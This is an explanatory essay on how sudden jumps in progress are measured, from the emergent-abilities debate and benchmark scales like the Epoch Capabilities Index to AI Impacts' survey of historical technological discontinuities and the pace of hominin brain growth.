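Suppose a task has 30 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is p³⁰. When p is 0.80, that is about 0.1%, so a test with 200 such tasks would most likely record no successes. At 0.90 the success rate is 4%, at 0.95 it is 21%, and at 0.99 it is 74%. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than 2 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 19.

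The formula is smooth, so a steady rise in p never produces a true jump in the success rate. But if one AI model gets 90% of steps right and the next one tested gets 99%, the success rate on the graph leaps from almost zero to three quarters.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about large language models, AI systems trained to predict text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, rather than against dates. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters,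 the adjustable numbers in the network. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose at 68 billion.

Some abilities have appeared without the redesign that experts thought they would require. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause and suggested a different one. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

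Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring could partly explain the sudden rises in performance. Giving credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answer even at sizes where scores were still flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

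Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden rises in language models' abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. They kept the models' answers the same and changed only the scoring. Quanta Magazine reported that when they scored addition by how close the sequence of digits came to the correct one, larger models did gradually better, with no sudden rise.

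Later experiments support the mirage explanation for some tasks but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a direct test on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Alongside right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers used two gradual measures: the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. A smooth rescaling of the score cannot produce a corner in a straight trend, so the result counts against the mirage explanation for these tests. However, the researchers measured a limited number of points, and a smooth curve that steepened quickly could look much the same at those points.

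Chance can also produce sudden rises. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments in which models of each size were trained repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting state and the order of its training data. On tasks that test whether a model can handle longer inputs than those it trained on, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did poorly. A graph with one run per size jumps when a run from the good group follows one from the poor group. With other seeds, the same task gives a smooth curve. The gap between the groups is a real difference between models, but the size at which it appears on the graph depends partly on chance.

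*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability emerges. Researchers should use a gradual score and separate easy questions from hard ones, because averaging them can create an apparent threshold. They should also vary the prompts and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible rise in performance.

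A gradual score isn't necessarily the truer one. In the 30-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only nine percentage points, but it also cuts the error rate tenfold. Someone who needs a working program or a correct sum cares about the whole result, so for them the rise in success rate from 4% to 74% is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger point is that anyone who had measured per-step accuracy could have predicted the rise, while the success rate alone would have given almost no warning.

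### Joining two tests

Once an AI system scores near 100% on a test, the test can't measure further improvement, so long records often have to combine an old test with a harder new one. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. The old test adds 8 index points per unit of ability and reaches its maximum after three years. The new test continues from there but adds 12 points per unit. The index therefore starts rising faster after the third year, even though ability is still rising at the same rate.

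| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Index | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |

The index has a kink in year 3, with a slope ratio of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, although ability kept changing at the same pace. The steepness of f no longer cancels out of this ratio because f has a corner at the join, so f′ differs on either side.

Tests can easily differ in how many points they give for the same gain in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. A test with a wide spread of difficulty covers a larger range of ability, but its score rises less with each improvement. If 100 points cover 12.5 units of ability evenly, each unit is worth 8 points. If they cover about 8.3 units,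 each is worth about 12.

Comparing several groups on the same tests can help distinguish such a false kink from a real one. The false kink occurs at a particular score, 24 in the example, so a developer whose models are a year behind will show it a year later. If everyone's pace changes at a particular date, the leaders' and followers' trends will bend at the same time but at different scores. This comparison is less reliable if the followers' pace depends on the leaders', for example because they copy new methods with a delay.

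### How item response theory sets its units

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a more careful way to join tests. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' capability score, which treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a percentage score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

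expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The S-shaped curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score is the link function, in this case the logistic function.

Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty. But a model must gain about 13 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

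Estimating each test's slope can remove the false kink in the joined tests. If enough models take both tests, the analyst will see that two models 8 points apart on the first tend to be 12 points apart on the second. The method then gives the second test a steeper slope and counts both gaps as the same difference in ability. In practice, the overlap between tests is limited. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations.

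The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. These choices are harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

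The relative sizes of the gaps depend on the link function. With a logistic link, improving from 50% to 73% takes about as large a gain in capability as improving from 73% to 88%. With a straight-line link that stops at 0% and 100%, the second improvement takes only about two thirds as large a gain as the first, because it is 15 percentage points rather than 23. Ho and colleagues tried both links. The logistic link explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight-line link 86.8%, so these data give little reason to prefer either set of gap sizes.

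### Do equal ECI gaps mean equal progress?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a 10-point gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope should mean that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis rejects the claim of linearity. He accepts that a different link function would change the details but not the broad picture of progress, since models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks. He mainly objects to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in this way.

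Without that assumption, we can replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any strictly increasing function, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every expected score stays the same. The scores alone therefore determine AI capability only up to an order-preserving transformation, so they can establish which model is more capable but not by how much.

Lewis also considers the opposite strategy of choosing benchmarks that all have the same slope. This gives the Rasch model, in which each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. These are real units, but they measure success at answering questions. In chess, the odds of winning are close to what people mean by being good at the game, but a model whose odds of a right answer on a coding test are a thousand times another's is not obviously a thousand times better at coding.

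Even a metric with natural units can show a break on one scale and not on another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Lewis cites 50% time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to these minutes, this single update would have added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, it added about 1.3 doublings. The measurement is very uncertain at this length, and at an 80% success rate the update adds only about 40% as much as all earlier progress, but Lewis finds similar oddities throughout the exponential trend. His argument assumes that people can roughly judge how far apart models are in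 capability, as well as how they rank.

The ECI and the time horizon are nearly the same measurement on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon rises roughly exponentially with their capability score. The score at the frontier had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, which by their formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on one graph and an exponential curve on the other, and the scores cannot determine which scale shows its "true" shape.

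The rescaling derivation supports Lewis on the shape of the trend. We cannot conclude from a straight ECI trend that capability rises steadily, or from a gradual bend that it accelerates. The scores also don't support Epoch AI's claim that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because a different g would make a gain near the top larger or smaller than the same gain lower down.

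But Epoch AI has a stronger case when the slope changes abruptly. If the ECI kinks and g is smooth there, capability kinks at the same date with the same slope ratio, whether g is a logarithm, an exponential or any other function. Lewis's conclusion that the data determine only order holds only if g can also have corners. For steady progress to look like a doubling of pace, the scale would have to become twice as steep within the few points that frontier models cross around the date of the kink. If it steepened over a much wider range, the trend would bend gradually.

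A trend can show a corner, or sudden change in slope, if many similar new benchmarks come into use at about the same time, which is how Lewis explains an apparent speed-up in AI in 2024. An independent metric could test this kind of explanation, because two metrics that share no tests and are scored differently are unlikely to have corners at the same point by coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real break if both switched to similar tests at the same time.

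Temperature once lacked a good scale too. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers made with them give slightly different readings between their fixed points. Scientists resolved the problem by improving their theory of heat and their instruments together. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, so Lewis falls back on asking narrower questions. He considers economic measures the least bad general summary, because the amount people will pay for a better model at least has a unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking specific milestones and comparing models' outputs side by side. A milestone can show when an ability arrived, but not whether progress towards it was speeding up.

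## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trends?

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 12 contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. That is almost a third, but the researchers had looked for trends with jumps. A separate study of 50 technologies that were not chosen for their jumps suggests a figure closer to one in ten. Both estimates depend on a good deal of personal judgement.

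### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. The researchers asked questions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good examples, and searched for images of steep graphs. Some suggestions were devices, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others were trends, such as the height of buildings. The researchers then looked for data on related metrics, but they dropped many for lack of data and never finished about fifty of the suggestions. This left 38 trends in 21 areas, from particle accelerators to deaths from syphilis.

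The researchers chose each earlier trend by their own judgment of fit, without a formal test for breaks. Grace made the final decision on which discontinuities were robust, and required a bigger jump where the earlier trend was more ambiguous.

| | All over ten years | Over a century | Robust | Robust and over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
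| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

A single event can cause discontinuities in several trends. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust came from 10.

### The ten events

The table lists the ten events from Grace's update. The fourth column shows how many years ahead of the trend each event was, using the trend that the researchers chose, which was linear for seven events and exponential for the other three. The last column repeats the calculation with an exponential trend for all ten, using the same start and end points.

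| Date | Event | Record | Years early | With an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | 400 | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 200 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 | 12 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Greatest altitude | 227 | 60 |
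| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | 100 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 | 28 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 33 |

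The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times towards the 14 discontinuities because the researchers tracked three records for structures, and it broke all of them. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for weight and for cargo capacity. The 1919 flight also counts twice.

If every trend is treated as exponential, five of the ten jumps fall below a century. All ten still exceed ten years, so the choice between these two curves affects the size of the jumps much more than whether they exist. The second telegraph's jump shrinks the most because the trend before it already includes the first telegraph. An exponential curve that rises from steamships to a telegraph in 17 years is so steep that another enormous improvement is only slightly ahead of it.

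Another five events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years: the British warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), a set of pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

### Four jumps in detail

Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours, and it failed after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* converts delivery times into speeds to put ships and cables in one series. At the cable's pace, 140 characters took roughly four hours, equivalent to about 455 knots. The fastest ships had sped up from 11 to 14 knots over some fifteen years, a gain of about 0.21 knots a year. At that rate, ships would have needed about 2,100 years to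 match the cable.

Telegraphs had worked on land for years before 1858, but the record for transatlantic message speed includes only technologies that can cross an ocean. Years of progress on land therefore appeared in the record in one day, as happened with aeroplanes in 1919. The researchers had expected jumps to be more likely in such a narrow metric than in message speed overall.

The relative effectiveness of explosives, meaning the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit weight of the explosive, rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years, and then to around 4,500 with nuclear weapons in 1945. The jump is large on either trend, since the bomb came about 7,000 years early on an exponential one and about 3.8 million years early on a linear one. Grace suggests several possible reasons. Nuclear fission was a new source of energy, far denser than any chemical one, and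 a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work. By the time physicists understood the possibility, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destructive power, and rough cost estimates show no jump in explosive power per dollar.

A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. In AI Impacts' data, the record for that temperature rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found that YBCO, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, superconducts at about 93 kelvin. The gain of 58 kelvin equaled about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts puts the pace after YBCO at 5.7 kelvin a year, nearly 14 times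 as fast as before. Even at that pace, a gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about ten years, so the 1987 record was a sudden jump as well as the start of faster growth.

The George Washington Bridge, with a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly doubled the previous record of 1,850 feet. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck helps hold it steady, so it needs less stiffening. Most long suspension bridges of the time had stiffening trusses, and their spans were about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. Ammann left the trusses out, and the ratio on his bridge was about 350. The crossing was also unusually valuable because it joined New York City to New Jersey. This is the most borderline of the four cases because the history of bridge spans is uneven. AI Impacts reports five discontinuities in that history that remain when the extrapolated trend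 is changed slightly, but Grace considers only this one clearly out of line with the rest.

### Trends without a jump

Particle accelerators improved enormously during the twentieth century without ever jumping ten years ahead of their trend. This was true for the energy of each particle, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. Progress in chess programs was even smoother. In the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018, the most noticeable departure was a point in 2008 four years ahead of the trend.

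Telecommunications engineers often measure a link by its bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of data it carries per second multiplied by the distance it carries the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that optical fibres arrived 27 years ahead of the trend if the metric had been growing exponentially. But its growth rate had been rising, and the researchers found that the logarithm of the metric grew exponentially. Against that steeper trend, no development was more than ten years early. The data also omit the better copper cables and the poorer early fibres. The researchers think that, with those included, the first fibres improved on copper by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the time. A 2023 notice on the page warns of uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts doubts that they affect this conclusion.

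AlexNet, a neural network, sharply reduced the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The result was only a few years ahead of the trend, although many people date the boom in neural networks from it. But the trend was based on just two earlier years of results, too few to establish what normal progress looked like, so the case is only weak evidence that progress is smooth.

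A ten-year discontinuity requires a much bigger improvement in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. Explosives had been improving by about 0.1% a year before 1945, so a new explosive 1.2% better than the last would have been ten years ahead of trend. The bandwidth-distance product was growing by about 11% a year when optical fibres arrived, so a ten-year lead required almost a threefold improvement. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral in France surpassed the tallest freestanding structure then standing by about two metres. AI Impacts calculates that this was 138 years ahead of trend, though Grace doesn't count it as robust.

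### Warships and the choice of curve

The choice of curve most strikingly affects the results for the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) models their cargo capacity as growing linearly until 1804 and exponentially afterwards. Eleven ships between 1701 and 1876 were at least ten years ahead of that trend. HMS *Warrior* produced the largest discontinuity, at 77 years. The ships' weight shows another six or eight discontinuities, depending on the version of AI Impacts' results.

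All of these vanish if the trend is hyperbolic. The researchers found that a single formula fits the capacity data well:

capacity = 1 ÷ (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. The formula implies that 1 ÷ capacity³ falls by the same amount each year. The largest ship of 1637 had a capacity of 1,522 tons and the largest of 1855 had 3,853, so 1 ÷ capacity³ fell to about 6% of its starting value in 218 years. At the same yearly rate, it would have reached zero in 1869, when capacity would have been infinite. *Warrior* was nine years ahead of this curve, and no other warship was further ahead.

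The researchers fitted the hyperbola after the fact. They know of no reason why ships should have grown this way, and they chose the cube because it makes the line straight. *Warrior*, like the *Great Eastern*, came too close to the asymptote to be very early on this trend. The hyperbola is more informative about earlier ships, such as HMS *Queen* of 1839, which was 41 years early on the exponential trend. *Queen* doesn't seem to have used any dramatically new technology, which fits gradually accelerating growth better than a sudden advance. But *Warrior* was one of the first two iron-hulled, armoured warships, built when wooden ships were reaching the limits of their material, so there was a physical reason to expect a jump, which the hyperbola would conceal.

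The *Great Eastern* also made extensive use of iron, and it held some size records for more than forty years. Nuño Sempere studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, using the length of passenger ships. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as the previous record holder, and no ship exceeded its length until 1899. Sempere therefore calls it a discontinuity of about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. The figures differ because he measured how long shipbuilders actually took to catch up.

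Sempere also examined the fastest journeys around the world. The first flight to set the record, in 1931, was 11 years early if progress is measured in days saved, and about 40 years early if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. The cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year early on the first measure and 27.5 years early on the second. The first measure leaves little room for a jump when journeys are already short, because times cannot fall below zero. The trend in days before Gagarin, if extended, would soon have reached negative times.

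### Books counted by the century

Printing is not on the list of ten, although it is one of the best-known breakthroughs in history. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in estimates of the number of books produced in Western Europe over the previous hundred years, recorded every 50 or 100 years between AD 600 and 1800. It found five, four of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Two came after the printing press, which AI Impacts dates to 1492, although Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450. The other three came before it, in 900, 1200 and 1300.

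Such infrequent data can make a change in growth rate look like a jump. AI Impacts estimates that book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. A hundred years of growth at the new rate therefore equals 242 years at the old one. In a series with one point per century, this change in rate alone would look like a discontinuity of 142 years. The measured discontinuity for 1500 is about 180 years, so a change in growth rate could account for most of it.

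Grace therefore thinks that the clearer effect of printing was faster growth. Book prices don't settle the matter either, because they dropped sharply after the press was invented but seem to have dropped about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Sempere objects that a robustness test that excludes printing is too strict, because when historical data are poor it excludes real jumps along with doubtful ones. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to count jumps across all of history. But these data are too coarse to show whether printing caused a jump, and its importance doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

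### What predicts a jump?

The researchers classified each trend by what it measured. A product feature is a desirable property of something people use, such as the size of a ship. A technical feature is a basic physical quantity, such as the intensity of a light source. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, is closer to the purpose of the product.

| Type of trend | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
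|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

One likely explanation is that designers can improve a single feature at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern* was a financial failure, and its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000. The Paris Gun, which holds one of the altitude records, fired small shells with poor accuracy. A determined engineer or a government with unusual aims can set a record for a single feature whenever the technology allows it. A measure of overall performance is harder to raise this way because it also reflects what the designer gave up.

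The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Records for ship size, structure height and Atlantic crossings account for 62 of the 88 discontinuities, and the trends within each of these areas overlap heavily. The researchers may also have found fewer jumps in overall performance because it is harder to measure. Only three of their metrics took costs into account, and for these they could often only look for strong evidence in either direction.

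A technology's fame is only a weak guide to whether it jumped ahead of its trend. Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton ginned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but that estimate isn't robust. Two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger jumps, though missing records may explain the apparent jumps. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it. Penicillin caused no ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The steepest fall began slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely, and an earlier medicine was already about as effective when patients took it. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was far less unpleasant.

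Jumps and changes in growth rate often occur together. Grace found a relatively sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In light intensity, an extreme case, progress averaged about 0.5% a year until 1943, when argon flashes (bright bursts of light from shocked gas) set a record about 1,000 years ahead of a poorly documented trend. Over the next 65 years, progress averaged 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. Grace concludes that people who see a discontinuity should expect a higher chance of further fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

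There are two reasons for caution. First, a kink in sparse data can look like a jump, as with the books, so the method may produce some of the association. Second, the figure of 14 in 15 measures how often a change of pace came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often a change of pace follows. Twenty trends had a discontinuity, so at most 14 of those 20 show the pattern. The share of individual jumps that led to faster growth is probably lower, because many trends had several jumps. For example, the record for the largest ship stood for decades after the *Great Eastern*, and nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years after the spurt of building that began with Djoser.

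All ten trends that the researchers treated as linear at some points and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with about half of the 20 trends that kept one shape throughout. Some of those ten trends may really have developed more erratically. For others, neither curve may have fitted well, as with the warships.

### From picked cases to a base rate

Grace reports several base rates, or frequencies, for large, robust discontinuities. About 32% of trends had at least one, and the average trend had about 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points and on average contributed 14% of all the progress in a trend. The yearly rate is relevant to whether next year will bring a jump. For whether a technology will reach a given level by a jump, the share of progress is more relevant, and it is far higher because each large jump adds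 a lot of progress.

All these figures come from trends that people suggested because they looked discontinuous. AI Impacts wanted to know how easy it is to find large discontinuities and when they arise, and did not try to draw a representative sample. It therefore treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technological trends in general. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps at other times. The robustness test also excludes real jumps in periods with poor records.

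Subjective judgements and errors in the data add further uncertainty. Grace says she corrected so many errors that more must remain. She would not be surprised if further work changed one or two of the ten events, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three. Since the ten events are spread over just nine of the 21 areas, losing three could noticeably change the overall rate. Choosing the hyperbolic trend for ships would remove the *Great Eastern* from the list, and would also remove 19 Royal Navy warship discontinuities from the total of 88 large and small ones.

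On another page, AI Impacts describes discontinuities of more than about ten years as rare in technological progress. In her update, Grace considers large discontinuities more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the team later found many discontinuities where they weren't looking for them.

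### Fifty technologies from a list

Estimating a base rate requires a sample of technologies that nobody chose for their jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, including condoms, candle making, radar and the steam engine. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had a discontinuity. He concluded that 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He classed 12 discontinuities as big, or 24% of the technologies. These were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

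Sempere guessed that a more thorough study would find a third of the big discontinuities to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. AI Impacts' investigations of eight of the same technologies provide a partial check on this guess. Sempere had put seven of the eight in his big category. According to a researcher who commented on his study, AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all of them large and robust. If three in seven is typical of the big category, about 5 of the 50 technologies had a large and robust discontinuity, or 10%.

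These percentages are per technology, so they are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 32% of trends. It is fairer to compare them with AI Impacts' count by area, in which nine of 21 areas (43%) had at least one large and robust discontinuity. If Sempere's figure is roughly right, picking promising cases multiplied the apparent frequency by four or five.

Even if Sempere's 50 technologies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with big discontinuities would run from about 14% to 37%, before accounting for errors in his judgements. He suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. The AI Impacts researcher pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, are so broad that they contain many technologies, and one of these could easily jump even if jumps were rare. Sempere compared broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24%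 of each, though medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group.

Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and archival research, a historian can make almost any development look continuous on some graph. He thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for large groups of people and for how they made decisions. Shipbuilding may have progressed gradually in Europe, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained away discontinuities in this way. He had counted radar as one, even though it improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. His definition was therefore broader than that of AI Impacts, since it included very rapid progress without a single leap.

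Sempere also estimated that, excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology ever has a large and robust jump gives about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. AI Impacts' yearly rate is also about 0.1%, but this agreement means little because AI Impacts averaged over trends with more jumps than usual, and some of those trends include thousands of years in which almost nothing happened. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever having such a jump from 10% to 30%, an adjustment he admits was not principled.

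### Discontinuities in management research

Management researchers used the term "technological discontinuity" long before AI Impacts did, but usually to explain why established companies fail. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They argued that long periods of small improvements alternate with breakthroughs so large that older technology cannot compete. They distinguished breakthroughs that build on companies' existing skills from those that make these skills obsolete. New companies tended to introduce the second kind, which also made industries more turbulent.

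This definition depends on how an advance affects competitors, not on whether it comes earlier than the previous trend would predict. Transistors made much of the expertise in vacuum tubes obsolete, and would have done so even if they had arrived on trend. A longer bridge can also be built a century ahead of the trend without putting any bridge builder out of business.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), measured performance more directly, tracking 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and display monitors. They found that performance improved in irregular steps, with long flat periods between sudden improvements. Many managers instead expect a technology to follow a single S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid improvement, then a plateau.

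The finding that technologies often advance in steps is compatible with the finding that few of those steps are decades ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would probably not count most of these steps as discontinuities, because a sudden improvement after a long flat period may only bring a technology back to its earlier trend. Manufacturers also release new models at intervals, so almost any product's progress will show steps if plotted in enough detail.

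## Did human intelligence arrive by a jump?

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 390. Among living apes, only the gorilla falls between them, at about 500. There seems to be a jump between humans and other apes because the hominins that once filled the gap are extinct. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage, around seven million years ago. One of them, *Homo erectus*, had a brain of very roughly 950 cubic centimetres and survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, so the gap has had its present width for less than 2% of the time since the split. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, a ranking of living species by brain size would show smaller steps, although the history of our own ancestors would be the same.

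*What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us*, a paper on how culture shaped the human mind, notes that our ancestors' cognitive skills left no direct traces, so researchers have to infer them from bones and artefacts. Much of the evidence on how fast the human mind arose concerns brain size, because researchers can measure the volume of a skull.

### The average pace of brain growth

If brain volume rose from 400 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 6.5 million years, its average growth rate was ln(1,350 ÷ 400) ÷ 6,500, or about 0.02% per thousand years. At that rate, brain volume doubles every 3.7 million years. Starting from today's size, average volume would increase by about six cubic millimetres per 25-year generation.

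Actual brain growth was less even. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) puts the brains of the earliest hominins at about 350 cubic centimetres. By three million years ago, the brain of *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking hominin, had reached about 450, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. On these figures, brains grew by 0.006% per thousand years over the first four million years and 0.037% over the last three million. The rate rose almost sixfold, though very few skulls survive from the early period.

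Neither average shows whether growth came steadily or in bursts, and the fossils are too imprecise to reveal short bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical spread of brain size among living people at about 10% and the long-run growth of hominin brains at about 0.04% per thousand years. A skull 10% larger than the average for its time is therefore as large as the average skull would be about 240,000 years later. Dates are also uncertain by around 100,000 years in the middle of the range, so a burst of growth that took 1,000 years would look the same as one that took 50,000.

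### Punctuated equilibrium and how to test it

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species change little for most of their existence, and most change happens in short episodes when a new species branches off. They called this punctuated equilibrium and contrasted it with phyletic gradualism, in which a whole species slowly turns into another. *Approaches to Macroevolution* treats the speed of change and its link to branching as separate questions. A species can change rapidly without splitting, and two species can diverge slowly after a split.

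The bursts are short only by geological standards, but *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia* explains that they happen so fast that fossils seldom record them. Missing intermediates are therefore weak evidence for the theory, since they would also be missing if change had been gradual and few fossils had survived. The testable part of the theory is stasis, a long period with little or no net change.

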